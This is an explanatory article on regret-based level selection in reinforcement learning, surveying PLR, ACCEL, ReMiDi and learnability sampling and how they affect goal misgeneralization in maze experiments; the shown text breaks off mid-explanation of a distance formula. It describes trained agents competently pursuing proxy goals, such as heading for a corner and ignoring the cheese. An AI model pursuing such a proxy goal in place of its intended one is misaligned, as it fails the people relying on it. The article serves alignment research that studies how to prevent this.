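# Diversity, novelty and ensemble disagreement as additions to regret-based level selection

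## Level selection, regret and proxy goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and a reward function scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. A program can generate millions of practice environments, so training requires a way to choose among them. A common method is to favour environments with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Some researchers also use signals that do not come from reward, such as how much an environment differs from the others.

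*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. Its maze is a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares, and in nearly every maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. With enough practice, the mouse reaches the cheese reliably. But two rules, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner", earn the same reward in nearly all of these mazes, so the mouse could learn either one. If the cheese is then placed somewhere else, a mouse that has learned the second rule will still navigate competently to the corner, even though the cheese isn't there.

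A *level* is one maze with fixed walls, start square and cheese square. The *student* is the agent in training. The designer rewards the *intended goal*, "go to the cheese". "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, which requires the same behaviour as the intended goal on most training levels but not on others.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard early account in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where their maze agent learned to head for the upper right corner. They contrast goal misgeneralization with a failure of capability, where the agent does nothing sensible in the new situation.

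Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tighten the definition by requiring that the agent could have carried out the intended goal in the new setting. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which was only a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. The reward function had been correct throughout. The definition requires only that the agent's behaviour fit a goal, not that the network represent one internally. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the term in much the same sense, applying it to agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested on more than 250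 unfamiliar environments.

The mouse could learn the difference from a maze with the cheese away from the corner. A *distinguishing level* is a level on which a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. The formal definition by Abdel Sadek and colleagues requires at least one proxy-optimal policy to fall more than a margin C short of the best possible return on the intended goal. Only one needs to fall short, because another corner-seeking mouse may happen to run over the cheese on its way. If walls seal the cheese off completely, every policy earns zero and the mouse learns nothing from the level, wherever the cheese lies.

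Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution. When α is small, ordinary training provides little signal to correct the mouse. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and α is 0.01. A mouse that plays perfectly on the other 99 per cent of levels and fails on every distinguishing one loses at most 0.01 of average return, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can produce a mouse that follows either rule. Choosing levels more cleverly can help only if the training process can reach distinguishing levels and the reward is correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both.

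### A teacher that picks the levels

*Unsupervised environment design* (UED) is training in which a teacher process adapts the distribution of levels to the student. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. The designer supplies a simulator with free parameters, such as wall positions, and the teacher sets their values. "Unsupervised" refers to the choice of levels, since the student still trains on reward.

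The simplest policy for a teacher is to ignore the student and draw levels at random from a fixed distribution. This is *domain randomization*, the usual baseline. Under it the student meets distinguishing levels at exactly the rate α. A teacher that minimizes the student's return does adapt, but it can do so by walling off the goal, and nobody learns anything from an impossible maze. Dennis and colleagues proposed regret instead:

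Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level, π is the student's policy, V is the expected return on that level, and π′ ranges over all policies. The return discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, so a shorter route earns more. With γ = 0.999 and cheese 20 steps away, the best return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that sits in an empty corner earns 0, so its regret is about 0.98. The same mouse has a regret near 0 on a level with the cheese in the corner. If the cheese is out of reach, the best return and the regret are both 0.

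A teacher that knew the true regret and could search all levels would choose the distinguishing ones for as long as the mouse ignored the cheese. If such a teacher and the student reach an equilibrium where neither can gain by changing its strategy, the student's worst-case regret is as low as any policy can make it. This result makes the approach appealing in theory, but real systems cannot compute regret exactly or search every level, and they are not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

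### The replay loop

Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent alongside the student and estimated regret as the gap between the two agents' returns. Most later methods dropped the second agent and used a *level buffer*, a stored set of levels that the teacher can replay. The idea goes back to *Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as foundational and widely used. The version that matters most here is *Robust PLR*, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021). One pass through its loop goes as follows.

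1. A biased coin decides whether to draw a new level or replay a stored one. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replayed half the time; Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so about a third of the time.
2. For a new level, the generator draws at random from the underlying distribution. For a replay, the teacher samples from the buffer and favours high scores.
3. The student plays the level. This is a *rollout*.
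4. A *regret estimator*, a computable stand-in for regret, turns the rollout into a score.
5. The teacher updates the buffer. A replayed level gets its new score. A new level goes in if there is room; if there is none, the teacher finds the stored level with the lowest chance of replay and swaps it out, provided the newcomer scores higher.
6. If the level was a replay, the training algorithm updates the student's policy. If it was new, the rollout served only to produce a score.

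The last step makes the method "robust", since the original version trained on new levels too. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proved that when the student trains on both new and replayed levels, its worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the optimum, where returns run from B⁻ to B⁺ and p is the share of play on regret-selected levels. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at one half, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the student trains only on replayed levels, the bound falls to zero. However, the student still has to play new levels without learning from them, which makes runs longer. In the corner maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed about 80 minutes per run for the regret-based methods and 40 for domain randomization, with the same amount of experience going into policy updates.

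Their settings show roughly how often rare levels appear. A run trained on 200 million steps, in batches of 256 parallel mazes with 128 steps each, and drew roughly two batches of new levels for every batch it replayed, for a total of about three million new levels. At α = 0.0001, about 300 of them would be distinguishing. The buffer held 4,096 levels, so it could keep all 300 if their scores were high enough.

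*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds edits to this loop. After the student trains on a replayed level, the teacher makes a few small random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall. The student plays the edited level without training on it, and the level enters the buffer only if its score is high enough. The method relies on regret varying smoothly, so that small edits to a high-regret level tend to produce other high-regret levels. Once the buffer contains one distinguishing level, edits can then produce more like it. Whether edits can produce the first distinguishing level depends on what they can change. In the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, edits could not move the cheese.

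ACCEL's students had a nearly perfect solve rate on held-out mazes, compared with less than 80 per cent for robust PLR. This is evidence of *zero-shot transfer*, meaning performance on unseen levels without further training. The experiment included no proxy goal, so it shows that the students became better at mazes, but not what they would do if the goal and a proxy required different actions.

### Stand-ins for regret

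The maximum in the regret formula is hard to compute because finding the best possible return on a level requires solving the level first. The two most common estimators are positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, according to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026). Both rely on the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining return from each state. V(sₜ) denotes the critic's prediction at step t, and T is the length of the rollout.

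*Positive value loss* looks for moments when things went better than the critic had predicted:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), with k running from t to T

The term δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ) is the one-step prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted new prediction minus the old one. The inner sum adds these errors from step t onwards, with a weight that is multiplied by γλ at each step (λ is a smoothing setting between 0 and 1). The maximum sets negative sums to zero.

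Positive value loss takes little compute because it needs only the latest rollout and the critic. Mead and colleagues point out that it is an odd proxy for regret, since a student on a hard level is more likely to do worse than predicted than better. A high score also doesn't always mean that a level is useful. In Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that positive value loss stayed high in the most complex configuration while the student rarely solved the levels it was replaying.

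*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) replaces the unknown best return with the highest return the student has ever achieved on that level, Rₘₐₓ:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ ( Rₘₐₓ − V(sₜ) )

The MaxMC score, which compares the agent's highest return so far on a level (Rₘₐₓ) with its value prediction at each state, looks more like regret. However, it needs a stored record for every level and enough attempts for Rₘₐₓ to come near the true optimum. It also suits only tasks that give reward at the end of the episode. For car racing, which gives reward throughout the track, Jiang and colleagues compared Rₘₐₓ with the value prediction at the starting state alone.

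Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a closely related estimator, *max-latest*, which subtracts the student's latest average return on a level from the highest return seen there and doesn't need a critic. For comparison, they also built an oracle that computes the true maximum return by finding the shortest path through each maze, which few real tasks allow.

Without an oracle, all the estimators can miss high regret on levels where the agent pursues a proxy goal and never finds the reward. Suppose the mouse has met one distinguishing level five times, run to the corner each time and earned nothing, so the highest return on record is 0. If the critic has learned to predict a return of about 0 there, MaxMC and positive value loss are about 0 and max-latest is exactly 0, although the true regret is 0.98. All three scores would rise after a single rollout in which the mouse reached the cheese by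 chance.

### From scores to replay

Scores do not set the replay probabilities directly. The usual scheme sorts the buffer by score and uses only the ranks:

P(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β)

The temperature β controls how strongly the teacher favours the top-ranked levels. With three levels and an exponent 1/β of 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which sum to 1.833, so the levels get probabilities of 0.545, 0.273 and 0.182. Published settings are much steeper. The table gives the probabilities of the same three levels at the temperatures that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (0.3) and Abdel Sadek and colleagues (0.1) used in their mazes.

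| Rank by score | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.889 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.273 | 0.088 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.023 | below 0.001 |

Because only the order of the scores matters, a level that scores slightly above the next one gains as much sampling probability as a level that scores far above it. At low temperatures, a small change in the order near the top can change most of what the student practises on.

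A level's score dates from the last time the student played it, so it goes out of date as the student learns. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel therefore mixed in a second distribution, which gives each level a probability in proportion to its *staleness*, the number of episodes since the teacher last sampled it. If the teacher last sampled the three levels 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago, their staleness probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With 30 per cent of the weight on staleness and β at 1, the final probabilities are 0.412, 0.281 and 0.307, so the lowest-scoring level now comes up more often than the middle one. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also combines score and staleness to sample levels from its buffer.

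Prioritized replay has never been a pure regret method in practice, because it also uses staleness, which depends on how long ago a level was last sampled and not on reward. Adding other reward-free signals is therefore a smaller change than it may seem.

### Signals that do not come from reward

The additions are of three kinds. *Distance between levels* favours a level that differs from those already in the buffer, either in its layout or in what the student does in it. *Novelty against past experience* favours a level that takes the student into states or situations it has rarely encountered. *Ensemble disagreement* favours a level on which several models, given the same input, differ widely in their predictions or actions. A weight w usually sets how much the added signal counts relative to regret, and when w = 0, levels are selected by regret alone.

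A maze with cheese in the middle of the floor differs from thousands of mazes with cheese in the corner, whether or not the mouse has ever found that cheese. A signal that detects this difference could keep the level in the buffer while its estimated regret is still zero. But a maze with a strange arrangement of walls is different too, and there are far more ways for a maze to be strange than to separate two goals. A reward-free signal has no built-in way to identify which differences matter.

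A natural measure of success is *amplification*, the share of distinguishing levels among those the teacher selects, divided by α. Domain randomization scores 1 by construction. If α is 0.01 and 30 per cent of the selected levels are distinguishing, amplification is 30. Most work on added signals reports zero-shot transfer instead. The two measures can diverge, because a student may get much better at running mazes and still run to the corner. The question is whether adding distance, novelty or disagreement leads the teacher to select distinguishing levels that regret scores miss, and how much extra computation this takes, how much training time goes to levels that are merely odd, and which of the guarantees that came with regret are lost.

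## Where regret-based selection finds the distinguishing levels and where it misses them

Training on many varied levels doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization if every level shares the one feature that matters. The classic case is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

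The varied obstacles had taught the agent to handle obstacles but gave it no information about whether the reward came from the coin or from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin moved at random in some of the levels. Moving it in 2 per cent of levels greatly improved the result, and larger shares helped further. The researchers counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin, so the improvement reflects a change in the learned goal and not just better skill at the game.

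Small changes to the relevant feature may not be enough either. In a maze version of the experiment, the cheese was placed at random within a region around the upper right corner, and the size of the region was varied. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In both experiments, the researchers knew the proxy goal and added the distinguishing levels by hand. A teacher that selects levels by regret has to find them without being given the proxy goal.

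### Two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved one result about ordinary training and one about regret. In both, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the student's training distribution and a larger share, q, of its deployment distribution. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training is imperfect, so it may stop at any policy that scores within ε of the best possible on its objective.

Ordinary training maximizes average return on a fixed distribution. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

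V(π; training) ≥ max V(·; training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max V(·; deployment) − qC

Here V is the expected return on the intended goal, and C is the margin in the definition of a distinguishing level. The proof constructs the policy so that it pursues the proxy goal everywhere and, in doing so, loses more than C on each distinguishing level. The resulting loss on the training distribution is at most α, which is too small for the training process to detect.

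The second theorem concerns minimax regret, where the student minimizes its regret against a teacher that always picks the worst levels for it. If π comes within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, then for every distribution of levels Λ:

V(π; Λ) ≥ max V(·; Λ) − ε

Regret on Λ cannot exceed worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can play every level optimally. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has regret of at most ε everywhere. Conversely, any policy within ε of the best on every distribution is within ε of minimax regret.

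Suppose ε is 0.01, α is 0.001, C is 0.9 and every deployment level is distinguishing. Ordinary training can then produce a policy that loses more than 0.9 in deployment, while a minimax-regret policy loses at most 0.01. The first theorem shows only that the bad policy is possible. Whether training produces it depends on which rule the network learns more easily.

The second theorem doesn't depend on α, so it would hold however rare the distinguishing levels were. But it assumes the teacher can find the highest-regret levels. If the teacher's choice falls short of the highest regret by up to η, the bound becomes ε + η. A teacher that misses mazes with a regret of 0.98 and selects mazes with a regret of 0 has an η of 0.98, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Most of the failures in the experiments come from a large η.

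### Three mazes and two measures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes. *Cheese in the Corner* is the maze from the previous section. *Cheese on a Dish* adds a dish, which lies under the cheese on most training levels and somewhere else on distinguishing ones. Picking up either object ends the episode, so a mouse that heads for a separate dish earns nothing. The mouse sees the maze as a stack of grids, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. The researchers added the extra copies to make the proxy goal more tempting.

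In *Keys and Chests* the mouse earns a reward of 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. A typical training level has 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good habit. That habit wastes time in a distinguishing level, which has 10 keys and 3 chests. The boundary between the two kinds of level is less clear than in the cheese mazes, because the time wasted on spare keys depends on where they lie. The researchers therefore classified these levels only by the number of keys and chests.

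The experiments varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. The students trained under domain randomization, robust PLR or ACCEL, and the two regret-based methods each ran with both max-latest scores and the oracle. In Keys and Chests, the oracle has to compare 21,600 possible collection orders for a single level, which helps explain why few real tasks allow an oracle.

The first measure was the student's average return on 256 distinguishing levels after training. A low return could mean that the student was pursuing the wrong goal or that it navigated poorly. To tell which, the researchers also measured its return on ordinary levels and its success at the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. The students that failed at the intended goal generally did well on both, so they could navigate but were pursuing the proxy goal.

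The second measure was the share of distinguishing levels among those the teacher selected, averaged over training. The amplification computed from this share cannot exceed 1/α, and the same amplification corresponds to very different shares depending on α. At α = 0.1, an amplification of 10 means that every selected level is distinguishing. At α = 0.00001, it means that one selected level in 10,000 is, which is unlikely to change what the student learns. Averaging over the whole run may also understate the success of a teacher that succeeds early, because once the mouse goes for the cheese, its regret on distinguishing levels falls and the teacher is less likely to keep selecting them.

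### How rare is too rare

Domain randomization needed an α of about 0.1 in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but only about 0.01 in Cheese on a Dish. Below those values, the students pursued the proxy goal.

The thresholds were usually lower with regret-based selection. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations of method and estimator produced cheese-seeking mice at α = 0.01, and some did so at lower values. ACCEL with the oracle worked in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. Robust PLR with max-latest was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods. The teachers selected distinguishing levels at a rate above α in every environment, except when they used max-latest in Keys and Chests.

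| Training method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | fails below about 0.1 | fails below about 0.01 | fails below about 0.1 |
| ACCEL with max-latest | works at 0.01, fails at some lower α | fails only at lower α than domain randomization | does worse than domain randomization |
| ACCEL with the oracle | works at every positive α tested | works at every positive α tested | works at every positive α tested |

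The thresholds for domain randomization suggest how much a teacher has to amplify distinguishing levels. If roughly one level in ten must be distinguishing for the corner mouse, a teacher working at α = 0.0001 must increase their share about a thousandfold. This is only a rough guide, since the required share may change during training.

The share of distinguishing levels that suffices also varies by task. Two per cent was enough in CoinRun but too little in Cheese in the Corner. In Cheese on a Dish, even domain randomization was somewhat robust at small α when a single grid marked the dish. Each additional copy of the dish made domain randomization more likely to fail, while the regret-based methods amplified the distinguishing levels about as much as before. The researchers suggest that the extra copies change how the student responds to a level without preventing the teacher from detecting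 the level's regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether longer training would close the gap by extending domain randomization in Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. At α = 0.001, the students gradually stopped chasing the dish. At lower values of α, the extra training brought diminishing returns, and the students never matched what most regret-based methods had achieved in 200 million steps. At the usual speed, the long run would take about five hours, compared with 80 minutes for a regret-based run. The comparison used three random seeds (independent training runs), so it shows the direction of the gap more reliably than its exact size.

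Choosing levels for their difficulty didn't work either. In Cheese in the Corner, selecting for low return instead of regret filled about 80 per cent of the buffer with mazes where the mouse could not reach the cheese. Only about 18 per cent of ordinary generated mazes had this problem. The students trained on these buffers failed even on ordinary levels.

An agent can have a good average return and still fail in particular places. In one test, a trained mouse from each configuration attempted the same maze layout with the cheese in each of 122 positions. More advanced methods and higher values of α produced mice that reached the cheese in more positions, but some of these mice still missed it in others.

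### Levels the teacher never meets

Robust PLR can replay a level only after the generator has produced it. A run in the cheese mazes generates about three million new levels, and at α = 0.00001 about 30 of them are distinguishing. Even if Robust PLR kept all of these, they would fill less than 1 per cent of its buffer.

ACCEL draws fewer new levels than robust PLR because it generates one new batch per replay instead of two. At the same α, it would sample only about 16 distinguishing levels. It still does better because its edits can turn each of these levels into many similar mazes. The edited mazes all keep their parent's cheese position, so 16 levels give at most 16 cheese positions.

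The student doesn't seem to need training levels with the cheese in every position. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while in the test levels it could be anywhere in the maze. The regret-based methods still amplified the distinguishing levels and in some cases produced mice that went for the cheese wherever it was. Domain randomization gave a low return at every size of square.

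Copying helps only once there is a distinguishing level to copy. At α = 0, the standard edits can never produce one, so there is none for a regret estimator to score highly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried three other kinds of edit, each making 12 small changes to a level, to see how much this restriction on edits mattered.

| Version of ACCEL | What the edits do in Cheese in the Corner | Result |
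|---|---|---|
| Identity (the standard one) | Change walls and start square, never the cheese | Copies distinguishing levels but cannot create the first |
| Constant | Make 11 such changes, then place the cheese anew, at random with probability α and otherwise in the corner | Worse than identity |
| Binomial | Give each of the 12 changes a 1-in-12 chance of placing the cheese anew in the same way | Between constant and identity |
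| Unrestricted | Make 11 such changes, then put the cheese anywhere | Fills the buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0 |

The constant version can create distinguishing levels but rarely preserves them. At α = 0.001, editing a maze with the cheese in the middle has only about a one in 1,000 chance of producing another maze with the cheese there. The binomial version doesn't move the cheese in about 35 per cent of its edits, so some edited mazes still have it in the middle.

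The unrestricted version succeeded at α = 0 with both estimators, so in that case limited access to levels had held the teacher back. An edit that can put the cheese anywhere is easy to write for someone who already knows that its position matters. A designer who doesn't know the proxy goal would have to let edits change every parameter of the level and hope that the distinguishing feature is one of them.

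The same limit applies to signals that don't come from reward. A score for distance, novelty or disagreement can change which levels the teacher keeps and replays, but it cannot select a level that neither the generator nor the editor produces. It could help when the level is produced but its regret score is too low for the teacher to keep it.

### Levels the teacher meets and scores wrongly

In Keys and Chests with max-latest scores, the teachers did not amplify the distinguishing levels, and ACCEL's students did worse than students trained on random levels.

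Max-latest uses the highest return recorded on a level as an estimate of the best possible return, which is reasonable only if the student sometimes does very well by luck. A mouse with a few keys will often run into chests by accident on a level with 10 chests, but rarely on a level with 3. The highest recorded return on a distinguishing level therefore stays low, and so does the regret estimate.

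Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a mouse can open up to 3 chests on either kind of level. On an ordinary level it averages 2 and has once opened all 3, so max-latest gives a score of 1, which equals the true regret. On a distinguishing level it spends its time collecting keys, averages 1 chest and has never opened more than 1. The true regret there is 2, but the score is 0, so the teacher wrongly ranks the distinguishing level below the ordinary one.

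Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's flexibility hurt its performance here. Robust PLR can only replay the levels that a biased estimator scores highly, while ACCEL also fills the buffer with edited copies of them. The oracle results support this explanation. ACCEL did well in the same environment with the same edits when it used exact maximum returns, so the difference in performance came from the estimator.

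An added signal is most promising here. The distinguishing levels are in the stream, and a level with 10 keys and 3 chests differs from one with 3 keys and 10 chests. A measure of distance between levels could detect that difference before the student had opened any chests. However, it might also favour odd arrangements of walls, and these experiments don't show which kind of difference it would favour more.

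### Regret that no student can remove

Even a perfect regret estimator would not solve every problem, because some regret may be impossible to remove when the student sees only part of the level. This problem does not arise in the three mazes, where the student sees the entire level and a single policy can in principle play all three perfectly.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other, and the student cannot tell which maze it is in. Choosing the correct arm gives a reward of 1, and choosing the other gives −1. The student can only guess, which gets it 0 on average, while a policy that knew where the goal was would get 1, so the student's regret stays at 1. The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which give a reward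 of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so regret on them is never more than 0.9. A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore keep selecting the T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn, and the student may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

They call this *regret stagnation*. The resulting student satisfies the minimax-regret objective, because no policy can get its worst-case regret below 1.0. This weakens the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. In its version for partly hidden levels, the student's return is within ε + g of the optimum, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the regret that no policy can avoid in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary, solvable mazes, g is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. The return on those mazes is at most 0.9, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

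Regret-based selection could miss distinguishing levels in the same way. Our corner-seeking mouse has a regret of about 0.98 on a maze with the cheese 20 steps away. If the buffer also contained many T-mazes with a regret of 1.0, the teacher would rank all of them above that maze. With the steep replay settings in common use, it would then seldom replay the distinguishing maze, even though the maze's score was correct.

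The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose is an algorithm called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions. It trains in rounds:

1. A teacher and student play the usual regret game until they reach an equilibrium, or in practice for a fixed number of steps.
2. The algorithm fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels selected so far.
3. A new teacher chooses among the remaining levels, and the student learns only in situations that it can tell apart from the earlier ones.
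4. The process repeats, for example for four rounds.

In theory, each round preserves the worst-case guarantee and never raises the highest regret on the levels not yet selected. The practical version keeps a separate buffer for each round. It rejects a new level if the student's entire experience there could also have occurred on a level in an earlier buffer.

Beukman and colleagues gave robust PLR perfect regret scores in several of their tests, so a poor estimator cannot explain those results. In the maze experiment, robust PLR's student trained almost entirely on T-mazes and performed poorly on ordinary ones, while ReMiDi's moved on to the ordinary mazes and did better. In another game, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. On some levels it could see the answer, and on others it had to guess, but the rewards were ten times as large. Robust PLR's student trained almost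 only on the guessing levels and in effect learned to guess, even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's students solved all the levels with a visible answer. In simulated walking tasks, the four-legged "Ant" robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust PLR.

None of the experiments included a proxy goal, so these results are about general performance. Beukman and colleagues also designed the tasks to have regret that no agent could remove, and they note that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to imperfections in current regret estimates, so better estimators could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also has to know which experiences are possible on which levels, and the researchers could compute this exactly only because their environments were simple enough.

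Rewarding novelty might also move a teacher away from the T-mazes, since they stop being new to the student after enough visits. But the teacher might then choose levels that are merely unfamiliar rather than distinguishing ones.

### What the usual scores track

Positive value loss and MaxMC may not track regret at all. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined both scores in JaxNav, a simulation of a robot that uses distance readings to navigate around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those that a policy trained by PLR with MaxMC never solved to those it always solved. They then reran the policy on each level and compared the scores with its success rate.

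MaxMC rose slightly with the student's success rate. True regret should fall as the success rate rises, so a score that rises with it steers the teacher toward levels with less regret. MaxMC also showed no correlation with *learnability*, defined as p(1 − p), where p is now the student's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, on a level the student solves half the time, and zero on a level it always or never solves. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the student had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones.

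Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is at fault, because their robot sees little of its surroundings and the remaining return is therefore hard to predict. The CoinRun experiments show another weakness. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted a much higher return near the end of the level than elsewhere, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. On a distinguishing level, the agent would reach the end, where such a critic predicts a reward, and receive none. The prediction errors there would be negative, and positive value loss discards negative sums. MaxMC would subtract the critic's inflated prediction from the highest return achieved on the level, which is zero, and so produce a negative score. Both estimators would therefore give the level a low score at the point where the agent's mistake is most visible.

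Max-latest uses no critic, which may partly explain why it amplified distinguishing levels in the two cheese mazes. Those mazes are also small and fully visible, and a mouse can reach the cheese by accident. The JaxNav findings therefore don't contradict the successes there, but they make it risky to expect the same from MaxMC or positive value loss on a harder task.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a replacement called Sampling For Learnability. By default, it tests the student on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels before starting again. They compared methods by testing each on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 random solvable ones. Sampling For Learnability did better on this test than robust PLR and ACCEL, both in single-robot JaxNav and in the grid mazes commonly used for this research.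 *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopts the same learnability score, citing these results. All of this evidence is about how well students solve levels, and none of the experiments tested which goal the students had learned.

Learnability can also miss distinguishing levels. If the mouse runs to the corner every time, p is 0 and so is the score. If it happens to find the cheese in 5 per cent of attempts, the score is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. A normal maze that it solves half the time scores about five times as much, although its regret is lower. The distinguishing maze would stand out only late in training, after the mouse had mastered most of the others and their scores had fallen to zero. The method also samples new levels each round and doesn't save any distinguishing levels it finds. At α = 0.0001, a sample of 5,000 has only about a 39 per cent chance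 of containing one.

In single-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues also tested a near-perfect regret score, the student's failure rate on levels known to be solvable. It performed as well as their own method. When they removed the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly because it favoured impossible ones. Any score computed only from the student's own results has this problem, because a maze where the mouse always runs to the wrong place and a maze with no route to the cheese both give a return of zero every time. Telling them apart requires another source of information, such as an oracle, a stronger second agent or a signal that doesn't come from reward.

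### The experiment still to be done

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that nobody had studied objectives based on diversity or learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization. They expected that such objectives might help to the extent that they lead students to train on distinguishing levels. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to add distance, novelty or ensemble disagreement to a regret score and then measure either amplification or the learned goal. The nearest later work is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

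A direct test could use *jaxgmg*, a public code library, still under development, that provides environments and baseline training methods for studying goal misgeneralization. Keys and Chests with max-latest scores would be a natural place to start, because regret-based selection is known to fail there even though distinguishing levels are available. An experimenter could mix in an added signal at several values of w, including 0, and record both the return on distinguishing levels and the share that the teacher selects. A regret-based run in that environment takes about 110 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. Five values of α, four of w and eight seeds would make 160 runs, or about 290 processor-hours plus the time needed to compute the added signal, compared with 1,200 processor-hours for the main experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

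## Diversity-induced level replay

Suppose a level buffer holds two mazes that differ by one wall in a dead end, and the student does badly on both. Both get high regret scores, so the teacher replays both, although practice on one would teach the student nearly everything it could learn from the other. In *Generalization through Diversity*, Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) argue that this is a general problem with regret-based selection, because a high regret score suggests that a level is worth practising, but not that it adds anything to the levels already in the buffer. Their method, Diversity Induced Prioritized Level Replay (DIPLR), adds a measure of distance between levels to robust PLR.

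Near copies of a level can be useful against goal misgeneralization. ACCEL did well in the cheese mazes because its edits turned a few distinguishing levels into many similar ones, and a teacher that thins out copies could undo that. In Keys and Chests, the copies were mostly of the wrong levels, so thinning them out might have helped. The effect of a diversity term therefore depends on which levels its distance measure treats as copies.

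### The distance between two levels

DIPLR compares what the student does on two levels instead of comparing their layouts. The *occupancy distribution* is how often a policy visits each state-action pair on a level:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Pr is the probability that the student is in state s and takes action a at step t. The factor γᵗ gives later steps less weight, and 1 − γ scales the total to 1. (The paper prints the formula without γᵗ.) The algorithm treats the state-action pairs from the student's rollouts as a sample from ρ and never computes ρ directly.

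The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, as if each were a set of sand piles. Work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. Suppose the student spends its time equally on squares 1 and 6 of a corridor on one level, and on squares 2 and 8 on another. The cheapest plan moves half the sand from 1 to 2 and half from 6 to 8, at a cost of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. Sending the sand from 1 to 8 and from 6 to 2 would cost 5.5. In symbols:

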